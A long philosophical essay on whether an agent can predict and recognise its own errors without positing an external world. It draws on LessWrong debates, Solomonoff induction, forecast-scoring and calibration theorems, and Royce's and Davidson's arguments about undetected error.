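# Whether an agent can reason about its own errors without positing an external world, and whether Solomonoff induction needs one

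## The claim that prediction needs only maps

The map–territory distinction separates a representation of the world from the world itself. The phrase goes back to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in the 1930s that a map is not the territory it represents. Most people who use the distinction assume that there is a world and that beliefs are more or less accurate maps of it. A minority think an agent needs only models and observations to predict, notice its mistakes and improve, without assuming a territory. Their critics reply that calling something a mistake already presupposes a reality.

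Suppose a woman ties her shoes in the morning and still believes at noon that the laces are tied. Her belief is a map, in the broad sense of any model, belief or program an agent uses to predict what it will observe. It leads her to expect a neat bow when she looks down, but she sees a loose end. That sight is an observation, an input she receives, and the gap between it and the bow she expected is a prediction error. If she had assigned a probability to the laces being tied, the error would have a size, and it would be larger at 90 per cent than at 60. The territory is the lace itself, which came undone at ten o'clock regardless of what anyone believed. Everyone in the dispute accepts the belief, the observation and the prediction error, but they disagree about whether prediction also requires positing the lace.

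Realists hold that the shoelace exists independently of all models, and that her belief that it was tied was false from ten o'clock on, two hours before she had any sign of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, defends this position in *The Useful Idea of Truth*. He argues that beliefs determine what a person predicts, but only reality determines what the person then sees. The shoelace example is his, and in it he traces light from the sun to the shoe, into the eye, and through the retina and visual cortex, until the brain registers that the lace is untied.

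### shminux: a model of observations and nothing more

The LessWrong writer shminux stated the map-only view bluntly in 2014: "There is no territory, it's maps all the way down." shminux posted this in *What are your contrarian views?*, a thread for opinions that the community was likely to reject. When another commenter asked what a map is if there is no territory, shminux switched to the word "model" and defined it as something that turns observations into predictions of further observations. On this definition, a model need not include any claim that the observations come from "reality".

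According to shminux, nobody has seen the territory. People have observations and assume an underlying reality that generates them. shminux grants that this assumption is fair and works well in many cases, but treats it as one more model, to be kept only where it helps. On this view, the useful part of the assumption is a weaker claim, that the future is partly predictable from the past. People can study their past experience, form expectations and see some of them confirmed. For shminux, that is enough to do science, which consists of designing, testing and refining models.

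Yudkowsky followed light from a shoe to the brain to show how a map gets its information from the territory. Using the example of a cat, shminux follows almost the same route, from light through the cells of the eye to the part of the brain that recognises a cat, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that there is no stage at which the models end and the territory begins. Any stage can go wrong. A realistic drawing can fool the viewer, or the brain can construct a cat where a raccoon would have been more accurate. Even the light rays are simplified descriptions of an electromagnetic field, and the series of descriptions currently ends at the Standard Model of particle physics only because physicists do not know how to continue it.

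Both sides accept all of the physiology, so it cannot settle the question. One commenter pointed out that the account of layers of processing is itself a map with "inputs from the territory" marked on it, as a realist would expect.

Shminux also argues from history. Several times people have thought their knowledge nearly complete except for one or two small problems, and those problems led to further surprises. Shminux infers that there are no ultimate laws to find, and that belief in a territory has failed its tests, since it seems to imply that we will one day have a complete map. This is the weakest part of the case. A territory can exist even if it can't be mapped completely, as a commenter replied, and unfinished physics counts only against people who expected to finish it. A better challenge came from someone who asked what the increasingly accurate models had been converging to if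 there was no territory. Shminux answered that predictions have improved, but that this doesn't show convergence because each new model raises more questions than it answers. For example, physicists can now explain why emitted light comes in quanta, but they don't know what to do with the infinite vacuum energy that their theory predicts.

In 2019, on the same forum, shminux put the position more carefully, claiming that a person can predict future observations accurately while postulating nothing beyond models of past ones. This claim is about what prediction requires rather than what exists, so unlike the slogan "There is no territory", it could be correct even if the world is exactly as realists describe it. When critics asked whether the claim was true or merely useful, shminux rejected the question, dismissing "true", "exists" and "real" as meaningless.

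The expected benefit is practical. People who postulate a territory argue about which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, or whether numbers exist, while people who stick to models ask what each interpretation is useful for. They find that the orthodox one helps to calculate cross sections (a measure of how likely particles are to interact) and that the many-worlds one helps with the border between quantum and classical physics. But shminux does not always avoid claims about what exists. When a critic asked whether the view meant denying the territory or being agnostic about it, shminux replied that there is nothing but models, and so nothing to deny.

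This view does not let people believe whatever they like. A model counts as useful when it predicts well and others can repeat the tests, so group agreement does not make a model useful. shminux accepts observed prediction errors but rejects the idea of an "actual" error behind them. In the shoe example, this means that nothing was wrong at eleven o'clock. The view also assumes that past observations are a guide to future ones. In shminux's terms, this assumption is itself a model, and a well-confirmed one. The confirmation is circular, as shminux more or less admits, but the realist's belief in a predictable universe is circular too.

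### Worley: truth as success in predicting experience

Gordon Worley's *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* (2022) reaches a similar position by criticising the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true to the extent that it represents reality accurately. Worley argues that to check a map against a territory, people must first suppose that the territory exists, before they have any standard for telling true suppositions from false ones. He proposes dropping that supposition and counting a belief as true to the extent that it predicts what we experience.

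His main reason is parsimony, since every extra assumption is one more thing to be wrong about. Probability theory supports this basic point, because the probability of two claims together, P(A and B), can never exceed P(A). He exempts experience itself from this argument. A person can suspect that she is psychotic or living in a simulation, but her evidence for the suspicion came through experience, so she has already trusted experience in order to doubt it.

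Worley keeps the metaphor of map and territory, but treats predictions as the map and experience as the territory. One commenter objected that this is still a correspondence theory, with experience in place of reality and prediction in place of representation. Worley granted the likeness, but answered that a prediction then has nothing to match except more experience, while correspondence theorists want some independent ground for the comparison. Another commenter disputed the view's parsimony, arguing that declining to explain how prediction works doesn't count as an economical explanation of it. This objection is serious for anyone who claims to have explained successful prediction, but less so for Worley, who is concerned with what a person must accept before she begins to inquire.

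An ordinary sentence such as "snow is white" shows the drawback of his proposal. On a correspondence theory, whether the sentence is true does not depend on the observer's eyesight. Worley cannot see how "the snow is white" would still differ from "the snow looks white to me" for someone who reasons purely from experience.

He still allows belief in an external world, saying in the comments that people may infer one from the evidence. He aims to infer as much as possible rather than assume it. A realist commenter pressed him on this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the grid has N × N cells, a list of N² binary digits describes it completely at each step. The commenter imagined creatures inside the grid, themselves patterns of cells. One of them asserts that such a list exists, though no creature could ever write it out, and cites as evidence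 the rules it has inferred, which keep predicting correctly.

The commenter thought the creature was plainly right and offered Worley a choice of replies. Worley chose the reply that the creature is right by coincidence and has no sound basis for its belief. The commenter then suggested that the creature treat the list as a hypothesis, whose probability climbs towards 100 per cent as its predictions come true. Worley agreed that this works, but only for a hypothesis, because nobody can learn from evidence what they have assumed from the start. This is a large concession, since it makes the creature's success more than coincidence.

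### Older relatives of the view

The idea that knowledge does not extend beyond experience is much older than LessWrong. In the late nineteenth century, the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach held that science describes, as economically as possible, how sensations depend on one another, and for a long time he refused to believe in atoms. Phenomenalists applied the same idea to ordinary objects. John Stuart Mill held that matter was a permanent possibility of sensation, so that "the lace is loose" is a statement about what someone would see or feel if they looked at or touched the lace. The map-only view is less ambitious, because it doesn't require translating talk about objects into talk about sensations. A model may mention laces and electrons freely as long as its predictions are correct.

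The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism differs from this view, though it can look like its respectable modern form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things and events are true. To accept a theory is to believe those claims and commit oneself to working within the theory. He still reads theories literally, as statements that are true or false, unlike instrumentalists, who treat them as tools for prediction.

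Van Fraassen also does not deny an external world. When Peter Byrne asked him in Nautilus whether there is an objective reality, he replied that the physical world "is certainly real; it objectively exists", and that it is a matter of fact whether electrons are real. He thinks science can succeed without settling such facts. Modern meteorology uses Newtonian physics, with forces that act instantly over great distances, and in his view the forecasts are just as successful whether or not those forces exist. He distinguishes the things people can observe unaided, including the lace, from the things they cannot. The distinction shminux draws is between observations and everything supposed to lie behind them, including laces.

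Van Fraassen and shminux are both cautious about belief. Van Fraassen thinks it less rash to believe a theory empirically adequate than to believe it true. He admits that even the more modest belief goes beyond the evidence, because an adequate theory must fit every observable event, past and future, including those that nobody will ever measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gideon Rosen argued that present evidence favours "this theory fits everything observable" no more than "this theory fits everything observed so far". The same objection applies to shminux, because anyone who expects a model to keep working is also going beyond what has been observed.

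### What it means to posit an external reality

Much of the quarrel comes from the phrase "positing an external reality", which people use for three different things.

One way to posit an external world is to assume, before inquiry begins, that it exists, and to let no evidence overturn that assumption. Worley argues against this approach, but it is unclear whether realists need it. A commenter on *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* observed that the map–territory picture requires only that some territory exist, and that an assumption does little harm if people remain free to revise it.

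Another is to include the reality as a hypothesis inside a model. The woman's model of her morning may contain a shoelace that persists while she isn't looking at it and can work loose as she walks. This model predicts the loose end at noon and a stumble on the stairs, and it is judged against other models by those predictions. Both shminux and Worley allow this, and it is what shminux means by calling the territory a sometimes useful model.

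The last is to hold that the reality exists beyond every model, so that the lace would have come undone at ten o'clock even if no agent had ever represented it. Only the realist affirms this, and it adds nothing to any forecast. If two agents run the same model, including the lace, and one also believes that the lace exists beyond the model while the other has no opinion, they will expect the same sights and stumbles. The realist therefore cannot win the argument by making a forecast that the other agent misses, and shminux cannot refute the realist by forecasting well without the extra belief.

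### Why the dispute turns to Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction came up almost at once in the 2014 thread, when a commenter asked shminux whether the universe was supposed to work that way, and added that even such a universe would have a territory. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised the method in the 1960s as an ideal of prediction. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the symbols observed so far, with shorter programs getting more weight, and forecasts the next symbol from the programs' combined predictions. No computer can carry it out in full. It is useful in this dispute because anyone can check that its definition mentions only strings, programs and weights.

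Some people still find a territory in Solomonoff induction. One of shminux's critics argued that any program which reproduces the observations must have some part that determines them, and that this part deserves the name "reality". The reply was that the program is a model like any other. The best-known theorem about how well Solomonoff induction predicts applies to strings generated by a true probability distribution, which is not described to the predictor. A realist can regard this distribution as the territory, while a defender of the map-only view can call it a device in a proof, which the predictor never uses.

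## A weather forecaster who keeps only a record of forecasts and outcomes

Each evening from Sunday to Thursday, a forecaster writes down the probability that it will rain the next day. When that day is over, she writes beside the forecast whether it rained. Her notebook contains only these forecasts and outcomes, with no theory of the weather. She scores each forecast by counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, then squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

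| Day | Forecast of rain | Outcome | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.8 | rain (1) | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Tuesday | 0.8 | rain (1) | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | dry (0) | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Thursday | 0.3 | dry (0) | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Friday | 0.9 | rain (1) | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Mean | | | 0.108 | 0.53 |

The mean squared error is her Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. A perfect score is zero. She did better than someone who forecast 0.5 every day, who would have scored 0.25 whatever the weather. She can also see that Wednesday accounts for two thirds of her total error, and she may want to look again at whatever made her say 0.6. She can work all of this out from the two columns, without knowing the true chance of rain on Wednesday or having an opinion about whether there was one.

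The last column gives the logarithmic score, which penalizes her each day by −log₂ of the probability she gave to what actually happened. On Wednesday she gave a dry day 0.4, so her penalty was 1.32 bits, while someone who always says 0.5 gets a penalty of exactly one bit every day. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. If she had called rain certain on Wednesday, her squared error would have been 1, the maximum, but her logarithmic penalty would have been infinite. Because logarithms add where probabilities multiply, her total of 2.63 bits is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the whole week's weather, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.16. The person who always says 0.5 gave the same week 1/32, or about 0.03.

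Under either score, the forecaster gets the best expected result by writing down what she believes. Suppose she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. If she writes 0.7, she expects a squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and if she rounds up to 1, she expects 0.3. She calculates both expectations from her own belief, so even here she doesn't need to assume that there is a true chance of rain.

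### Calibration, and how to improve from the record alone

A forecast of 70 per cent is compatible with both rain and a dry day, so it takes many days to refute it. The statistician Philip Dawid gave the usual test in 1982, and Foster and Vohra's survey of the field, *Calibration* (2011), starts from it. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecast was close to 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast value. The survey takes a real example from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios that came about 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that came about 12 per cent of the time.

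The calibration score turns this into a number. If the forecaster used the value p on n(p) of t days, and it rained on a fraction ρ(p) of them, the score is

K = Σ (n(p)/t) × (ρ(p) − p)²,

summed over all the values she used. Five days are far too few for this. Our forecaster used 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 once each, and a value used once can only have a frequency of 0 or 1. Her calibration score comes out at 0.108, the same as her Brier score, and nobody should conclude from it that she is badly calibrated.

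Even over a long run, calibration is a poor measure of skill. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 per cent and is always right, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the weather is within each group of days that share a forecast. The first forecaster's two groups are all wet and all dry, while the second's only group is half wet and half dry. A third forecaster who said 75 per cent on wet days and 25 per cent on dry days would also separate the two perfectly, but with the wrong probabilities, for a refinement score of 0 and a calibration score of 1/16.

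A forecaster can easily correct miscalibrated forecasts using only her record, which matters to the dispute over whether an agent needs to posit an external world. If it has rained on 40 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, she should say 40 the next time she is inclined to say 70. Foster and Hart prove that if she always replaces her intended forecast with the past frequency of rain on days when she intended that same forecast, then in the long run she lowers her Brier score by at least the amount of her old calibration score. They assume nothing about the weather, which may have no stable pattern or even be chosen by an opponent who wants her to fail. The rule won't help her tell wet days from dry ones, though. She has to find a pattern to do that, such as rain tending to last exactly two days.

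### Dawid's prequential principle

Dawid went on to judge forecasters by the record alone. His approach, which he named prequential in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), was to use any method of inference to forecast observations one at a time, then compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999) stated the rule behind this approach as the weak prequential principle: a criterion for assessing a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy behind the forecasts.

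Under Dawid's principle, two forecasters who both wrote the five numbers in the table get the same mark, even if they would have made different forecasts in other weather. If Monday had been dry, for example, one might have said 0.1 for Tuesday and the other 0.7. Before the week began, the first would then have given rain on Tuesday an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the second 0.78. A judge who compared Tuesday's weather with those overall probabilities would be marking them on what they would have said after a dry Monday, even though Monday was wet.

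The principle seems to support the map-only view, but a realist can ask why anyone should trust these criteria. Dawid and Vovk's first answer assumes a true source. Suppose some probability distribution generates the weather and the forecaster knows it. Then, whatever the distribution is, the average difference between her forecasts and the outcomes will almost certainly tend to zero, so it makes sense to demand the same of other forecasters.

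They then give a second justification, which uses a gambler and doesn't assume a source. The gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt, and bets at odds that are fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. If he can grow rich without limit, the forecasts were bad. If the person who always says 0.5 had accepted such bets during the five days, a gambler who staked his money according to our forecaster's probabilities would have ended with about £5.16. That is the probability our forecaster gave to the week's outcomes divided by the probability the other person gave them. Dawid and Vovk show that games like this recover the standard criteria without assuming any underlying distribution, though a realist may still find it easier to think in terms of a true one.

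### Does a failed forecast already imply a reality?

In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky argues for separating beliefs from reality because expectations sometimes fail. Our forecaster thought rain was more likely than not on Wednesday, and the day was dry. If her beliefs determined both what she predicted and what she saw, the two would always match. Yudkowsky therefore wants a separate name for whatever determines the results. For example, a man who is sure he can fly may step off a cliff because of that belief, but the belief doesn't determine whether he falls.

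He also imagines an artificial intelligence, working alone, that has stored a 98 per cent probability that it is daytime and the sky is clear. It predicts that its camera will register blue. If someone has shipped the computer to another continent, the camera registers night instead. The system can recover because its model distinguishes "the camera registers blue when the sky is clear" from "the camera registers blue when I believe the sky is clear". Changing the stored belief would not change what the camera registers.

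Yudkowsky grants that the system could manage all this without a general concept of truth. He thinks the concept becomes useful for working out how to form better beliefs, as in the lesson that nobody draws an accurate map of a city without going out to look at the buildings. But some lessons of this kind need only the record of forecasts and outcomes, such as the rule that forecasts corrected by past frequencies score better than uncorrected ones. A map-only forecaster can't give Yudkowsky's explanation of why such rules work, which is that true beliefs tend to predict better than false ones.

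One of shminux's critics made a similar point by asking how anyone can define predictive error, as opposed to our perception of it, except relative to the territory. In response, shminux accepted only observed prediction error, and this answer is correct for the notebook. Wednesday's error is (0.6 − 0)², and both numbers are on the page. If the forecaster later learns that her rain gauge was blocked on Wednesday, she learns it from a further observation and corrects the entry. The case of a mistake that no observation ever reveals is harder, and the five-day record doesn't settle it.

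Still, shminux's answer leaves out Yudkowsky's correct point that the record is useful only because the forecaster doesn't choose the outcomes. If she could fill in the outcome column as she pleased, she would score a perfect zero every day, and the score wouldn't measure how well she forecasts.

Saying that the forecaster "doesn't choose" the outcomes needs some qualification, because they may depend on her forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a rain-maker who reads the day's forecast and makes it rain if and only if the stated probability of rain is below 0.5. In one sense the forecaster controls the weather, since she can get a dry day by writing 0.9. But she can't get a good score, because her squared error is at least 0.25 whatever she writes. She has no say over the rule that connects her forecast with the outcome. If she did, there would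 be no difference between predicting well and making things up.

Such a limit is already a territory in a thin sense. On Worley's usage in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, the outcome column counts as one, and so do what Shminux calls observations. Realists defend a thicker territory, which includes the rain that fell on days the notebook doesn't cover. The scores would be the same whether the word "rain" in the notebook came from clouds, from the rain-maker, or from a friend who tossed a coin each evening and reported the result as weather.

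A failed forecast shows that the forecaster's forecasts didn't settle the outcome. Concluding that something else settled it is a further step. A realist can fairly object that clouds, rain-makers and friends all exist apart from her, so every one of these stories contains a territory, and that makes the step a natural one. But the conclusion is an explanation of the record, probably a good one, and she can keep the record, score it and improve on it without giving that explanation. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks beliefs make their own outcomes, but Shminux doesn't think that.

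### What a good record cannot show

A man who looks at a clock stopped at three once a day, always at exactly three, could write down its readings for a year without finding an error. A working clock would have given him the same notebook. A single look at four o'clock would expose the fault, but he couldn't learn from his record that he needs to look at another time.

The stopped clock gets its good record by luck, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get one by design. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 1998) proves that, for any tolerance above zero, she can choose her forecasts at random from a fine enough list of values in a way that will very probably bring her calibration score below that tolerance in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. The probability comes only from her own random draws, and the theorem assumes nothing about what produces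 the weather.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather and wants her calibration score to be high. If he had to announce his plan, which may itself involve chance, she could work out how likely rain was each day and forecast the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough run, her expected calibration score would then be at most 1/k. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, she must therefore have a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every plan, even if she doesn't know which one she faces, and she needs no meteorology to follow it.

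The opponent may know everything except her random draw, including all past forecasts, but must fix the day's weather before seeing the draw. An opponent who saw the forecast first could ruin any forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever her forecast was low and never when it was high. Oakes (1985) used a milder opponent against forecasters who don't randomise. On days when the forecast is 70 per cent, for instance, it rains with a probability of 30 per cent. The guarantee also takes time. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that, under the randomised strategies in the literature, calibration error after T days shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as long.

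The forecaster needs to randomise partly because the strict definition of calibration groups days with a forecast of 69.9 per cent separately from days with 70. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart use a weaker definition that smoothly blends neighbouring forecasts. A forecaster can meet it by following a fixed rule without random draws, even if the rain-maker sees each forecast first. They explain that such guarantees are possible because the forecaster chooses each number so that today's error will tend to offset her past errors. They suggest calling this "backcasting", because she is correcting her past record rather than predicting tomorrow's weather.

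Checking for patterns as well can expose a forecaster who is calibrated overall, but Foster and Vohra report that it helps less than one might hope. If the weather runs dry, dry, rain, rain and then repeats, a constant forecast of 50 per cent is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a judge who looked only at those days would find the forecast miscalibrated. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated on an infinite list of such checks at once, including every check that a computer could carry out on the past outcomes.

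### Sandroni's theorem and the ways around it

Perhaps calibration is just a bad test. Alvaro Sandroni showed that the trouble is far more general. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered any rule at all that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. His theorem has these conditions:

- The judge decides after a fixed, finite number of days.
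- A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever those true probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

Under these conditions, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a game. If the opponent announced the distribution he would draw the weather from, the forecaster could forecast from it, and by the second condition she would pass. The minimax theorem then gives her one strategy that works against every distribution. Keeping the test secret does little to stop her, because she can treat it as a random mixture of tests she knows.

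The second condition rules out the simplest test, a fixed pass mark such as a Brier score below 0.15. If each day's rain is like the toss of a fair coin, even a forecaster who knows this will score about 0.25 and fail. To set a fair mark, the judge would have to know in advance how predictable the weather was. For the same reason, Foster and Vohra hold that scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't certify one forecaster against an unknown distribution.

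Letting the test run forever doesn't help the judge either. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to infinite sequences of daily forecasts, for every test that is a Borel function, which includes practically any rule a person could write down. One exception is a test whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assert that certain sets exist without constructing them. In another, the forecaster must give a probability every day for something that no finite number of days can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often.

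Other escapes drop one of the conditions, for example by letting the judge ask for more than the forecasts actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that true forecasts are likely to pass and that an ignorant forecaster cannot game, but it requires the forecaster to commit at the outset to a probability distribution over infinite sequences of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must use predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet observed. Similarly, to expose the clock, the man must ask what it would show at four o'clock, when he hasn't looked. Dawid's principle forbids judging a forecaster on such answers.

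A judge who wants to stay within Dawid's principle can accept that some good forecasters will fail. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a test based on calibration that an ignorant forecaster can't game. Informed forecasters fail it for some true distributions, but the set of those distributions is small in a topological sense. The ignorant forecaster's computing power is also limited. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that is quick to apply, but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Sandroni's forecaster therefore exists mathematically, but in practice she may need more computing power than anyone has.

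A second forecaster helps most in ordinary cases. In the town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but one who says 100 per cent for wet days and 0 for dry days immediately gets a better Brier score. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found that when one of two forecasters knows the true distribution, a simple comparison can identify her within a fixed time. Comparison stops helping when none of the forecasters knows anything about the distribution. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni proved that several ignorant forecasters can independently pass a test meant to select one who knows it.

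Realists may take these results as evidence that knowing the weather is more than having a good record, and in Sandroni's theorem "knowing" does mean having the true distribution. Shminux would reject that definition but can still use the distinction, because a calibration strategy guarantees only that past forecasts will fit past outcomes. Whether or not they believe in an external world, people deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow have reason to prefer the forecaster who noticed that it rains every other day. But they have to choose between forecasters by their records, and the theorems show that a forecaster can produce a good record without noticing any pattern.

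## A false belief that nobody has yet discovered

Sally puts her marble in a covered basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box and shuts the lid. Sally will still believe it is in the basket until she comes back and looks. If she kept a notebook like the weather forecaster's, it would not yet contain a failed forecast, but most people would say she has been wrong since Anne moved the marble. This is an undetected error, a false belief that no observation has yet contradicted. It is a harder case for the map-only view than a wet or dry Wednesday, because the error can't be redescribed as a failed prediction.

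### What the onlooker compares

An onlooker who watched Anne has a model in which the marble is in the box. She also has a model of Sally's model, in which the marble is in the basket. According to a defender of the map-only view, the onlooker calls Sally wrong because these two models differ. She can also use the difference to predict that Sally will go to the basket and look puzzled.

Yudkowsky, a realist, uses the same story in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, but concedes that every comparison of a belief with reality takes place inside somebody's head. The onlooker can't compare Sally's belief directly with the marble. She can only compare her belief about Sally's belief with her own belief about the marble. When she calls one of her own beliefs true, she is comparing her belief about that belief with her beliefs about the world, which is why a listener usually learns no more from "I believe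 the sky is blue, and that's true" than from "the sky is blue".

He then asks whether talk of truth is just a way of privileging one's own beliefs over other people's. He answers with the argument from failed expectations, but as he says himself, beliefs don't collide with reality while a person sits at home with her eyes closed. Sally hasn't opened the basket yet, so her false belief hasn't led to a failed expectation.

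### When the onlooker is wrong too

Suppose the onlooker turns away to answer the phone, and Anne puts the marble back in the basket. The onlooker's two models still conflict. If "Sally is wrong" meant only that these models conflict, it would be true even though the marble is where Sally left it. So Sally's being wrong can't consist in that conflict, though the conflict can be the onlooker's reason for calling her wrong.

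Sally and the onlooker disagree about where the marble is, and if they bet on it, only one of them would win. A map-only thinker could say that Sally is wrong by the onlooker's model and right by her own, but that would imply that they don't really disagree, any more than people who prefer different soups do.

Appealing to a better-informed judge such as Anne doesn't always work, because the marble may have rolled out through a hole in the basket without her noticing. A more promising criterion is that Sally is wrong if she would see no marble on lifting the cover. This resembles Mill's account of matter as a possibility of sensation, and it gives the right answer in both versions of the story. But it relies on facts about observations that nobody makes. If "she would see a marble" only means that somebody's model predicts it, that model may be wrong too.

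The best map-only reply is to put the doubt inside the model. The onlooker can assign a probability of 95 per cent to the box and 5 per cent to the basket. She can then meaningfully say "Sally may be right and I may be wrong", because the marble's position and her opinion about it are separate in her model. If she hears that Anne was alone with the box for a minute, she can raise the basket's probability to 20 per cent without seeing the marble. Shminux and Worley both allow such a marble as a hypothesis to keep while it predicts well. A realist would add that the marble is already in one place or the other, but this doesn't change any of her probabilities.

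The mathematician George Pólya showed in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) how to estimate the number of errors nobody has found. Suppose two proofreaders work independently on the same text. One finds 20 misprints, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's misprints, so she probably catches about half of all misprints. Since she found 15, this suggests a total of about 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. A realist takes this as an estimate of misprints that are on the page now, while a map-only thinker can take it as a forecast of what further careful readers would report. On either view, a publisher can use the estimate to decide whether to pay for a third reader.

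### Royce's argument that error needs a judge

The American philosopher Josiah Royce went much further with the question of who judges the judge. In "The Possibility of Error", a chapter of *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885), he says he had come to doubt everything beyond the present moment. He then noticed that doubting a belief means supposing it may be wrong. Even his doubt assumed that error was possible, so he set out to find what makes error possible.

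Logicians usually defined an error as a judgment that fails to agree with its object. Royce asks how a judgment comes to have an object. A man who describes the penholder in his own room makes no mistake if a different penholder lies next door, because he didn't mean that one. He can only be wrong about the thing he means. To mean a thing, Royce argues, he must have it in mind. He seems bound to judge correctly whatever part of it he has in mind, and he isn't thinking about the rest. A marksman can miss because choosing a target and hitting it are different acts, but choosing the object of a judgment seems to be the same act as knowing it.

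Royce imagines two men who spend their whole lives locked in separate rooms. A lantern device sometimes projects pictures from the other man's room onto each man's wall. One prisoner studies the pictures, predicts how they will change, and supposes that they show a room like his own. Royce holds that this man can't be mistaken about the real second room, because he has thought only about the pictures and his interpretation of them. According to Royce, common sense puts any two people in this position, since neither's mind ever enters the other's thoughts.

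Royce finds the same difficulty in failed predictions, which matters for shminux, who counts nothing else as an error. The expectation is past by the time the event arrives, so Royce asks what makes the two thoughts concern the same moment. He rejects an appeal to memory because a memory is one more thought. The forecaster can answer modestly that her notebook puts each forecast in the same row as its outcome. This is enough for scoring, but Sally has no outcome to enter beside her belief.

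Royce's solution is a third thinker whose thought includes both the judgment and its object, and who can therefore see that they disagree. Since there are endless possible errors, and each was an error before anyone made it, he concludes that this thinker must be an infinite mind that contains all truth. He considers the objection that a merely possible judge is enough, so that an error is whatever a judge would find mistaken if there were one. Royce replies that a bare possibility is nothing unless something actual lies behind it. He compares a judgment that has only a possible judge to a man wandering in a wood with no idea where he is going. The man says he may have lost his way, because somebody wiser might be able to work out his destination.

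The argument impressed William James and helped establish Royce's reputation. Mander, in *Royce's Argument for the Absolute*, says that philosophers have largely forgotten it and sees no good reason for this except fashion. Part of it still works against anyone who says that each belief is true only for the person who holds it. Royce asks whether that claim is itself true for anyone else, because if it is, some truths hold for more than the person who believes them, and if it isn't, nobody else has any reason to accept it.

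Realists have reason to hesitate over the rest of Royce's view. He holds that everything that exists is present to a thought, so nothing lies outside one perfect map, whereas realists think a shoelace can come undone without anybody representing it. The weak step in his argument is the claim that a person can mean only what she knows. The description "the marble Sally put in the basket" picks out one marble without specifying where it is now, so Sally can mean that marble and still be wrong about its location. In the same way, the prisoner can think about whatever room the pictures come from. Royce anticipates this reply and admits that something like it must be correct, but he objects that nobody has explained how it works. That objection is fair, but it doesn't establish that an infinite mind exists.

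### Davidson's argument from surprise

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson discusses an example of an undetected error that he takes from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson doubts that the dog, strictly speaking, thinks anything. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in sight. Davidson argues that to have a belief about a tree, a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. He grants that people explain dogs quite well by crediting them with beliefs, but he doesn't think this shows that dogs have beliefs.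 Someone who knew no engineering could likewise explain a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy the aeroplane.

Davidson argues that a creature needs the concept of belief in order to have any beliefs, and that it needs language in order to have that concept. He supports the first claim with an example of surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson says that if the man had held no beliefs, something might have startled him but could not have surprised him. To be surprised, the man must be aware that what he believes now differs from what he believed before, so he must believe that his earlier belief was false. The idea of a false belief brings with it the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes.

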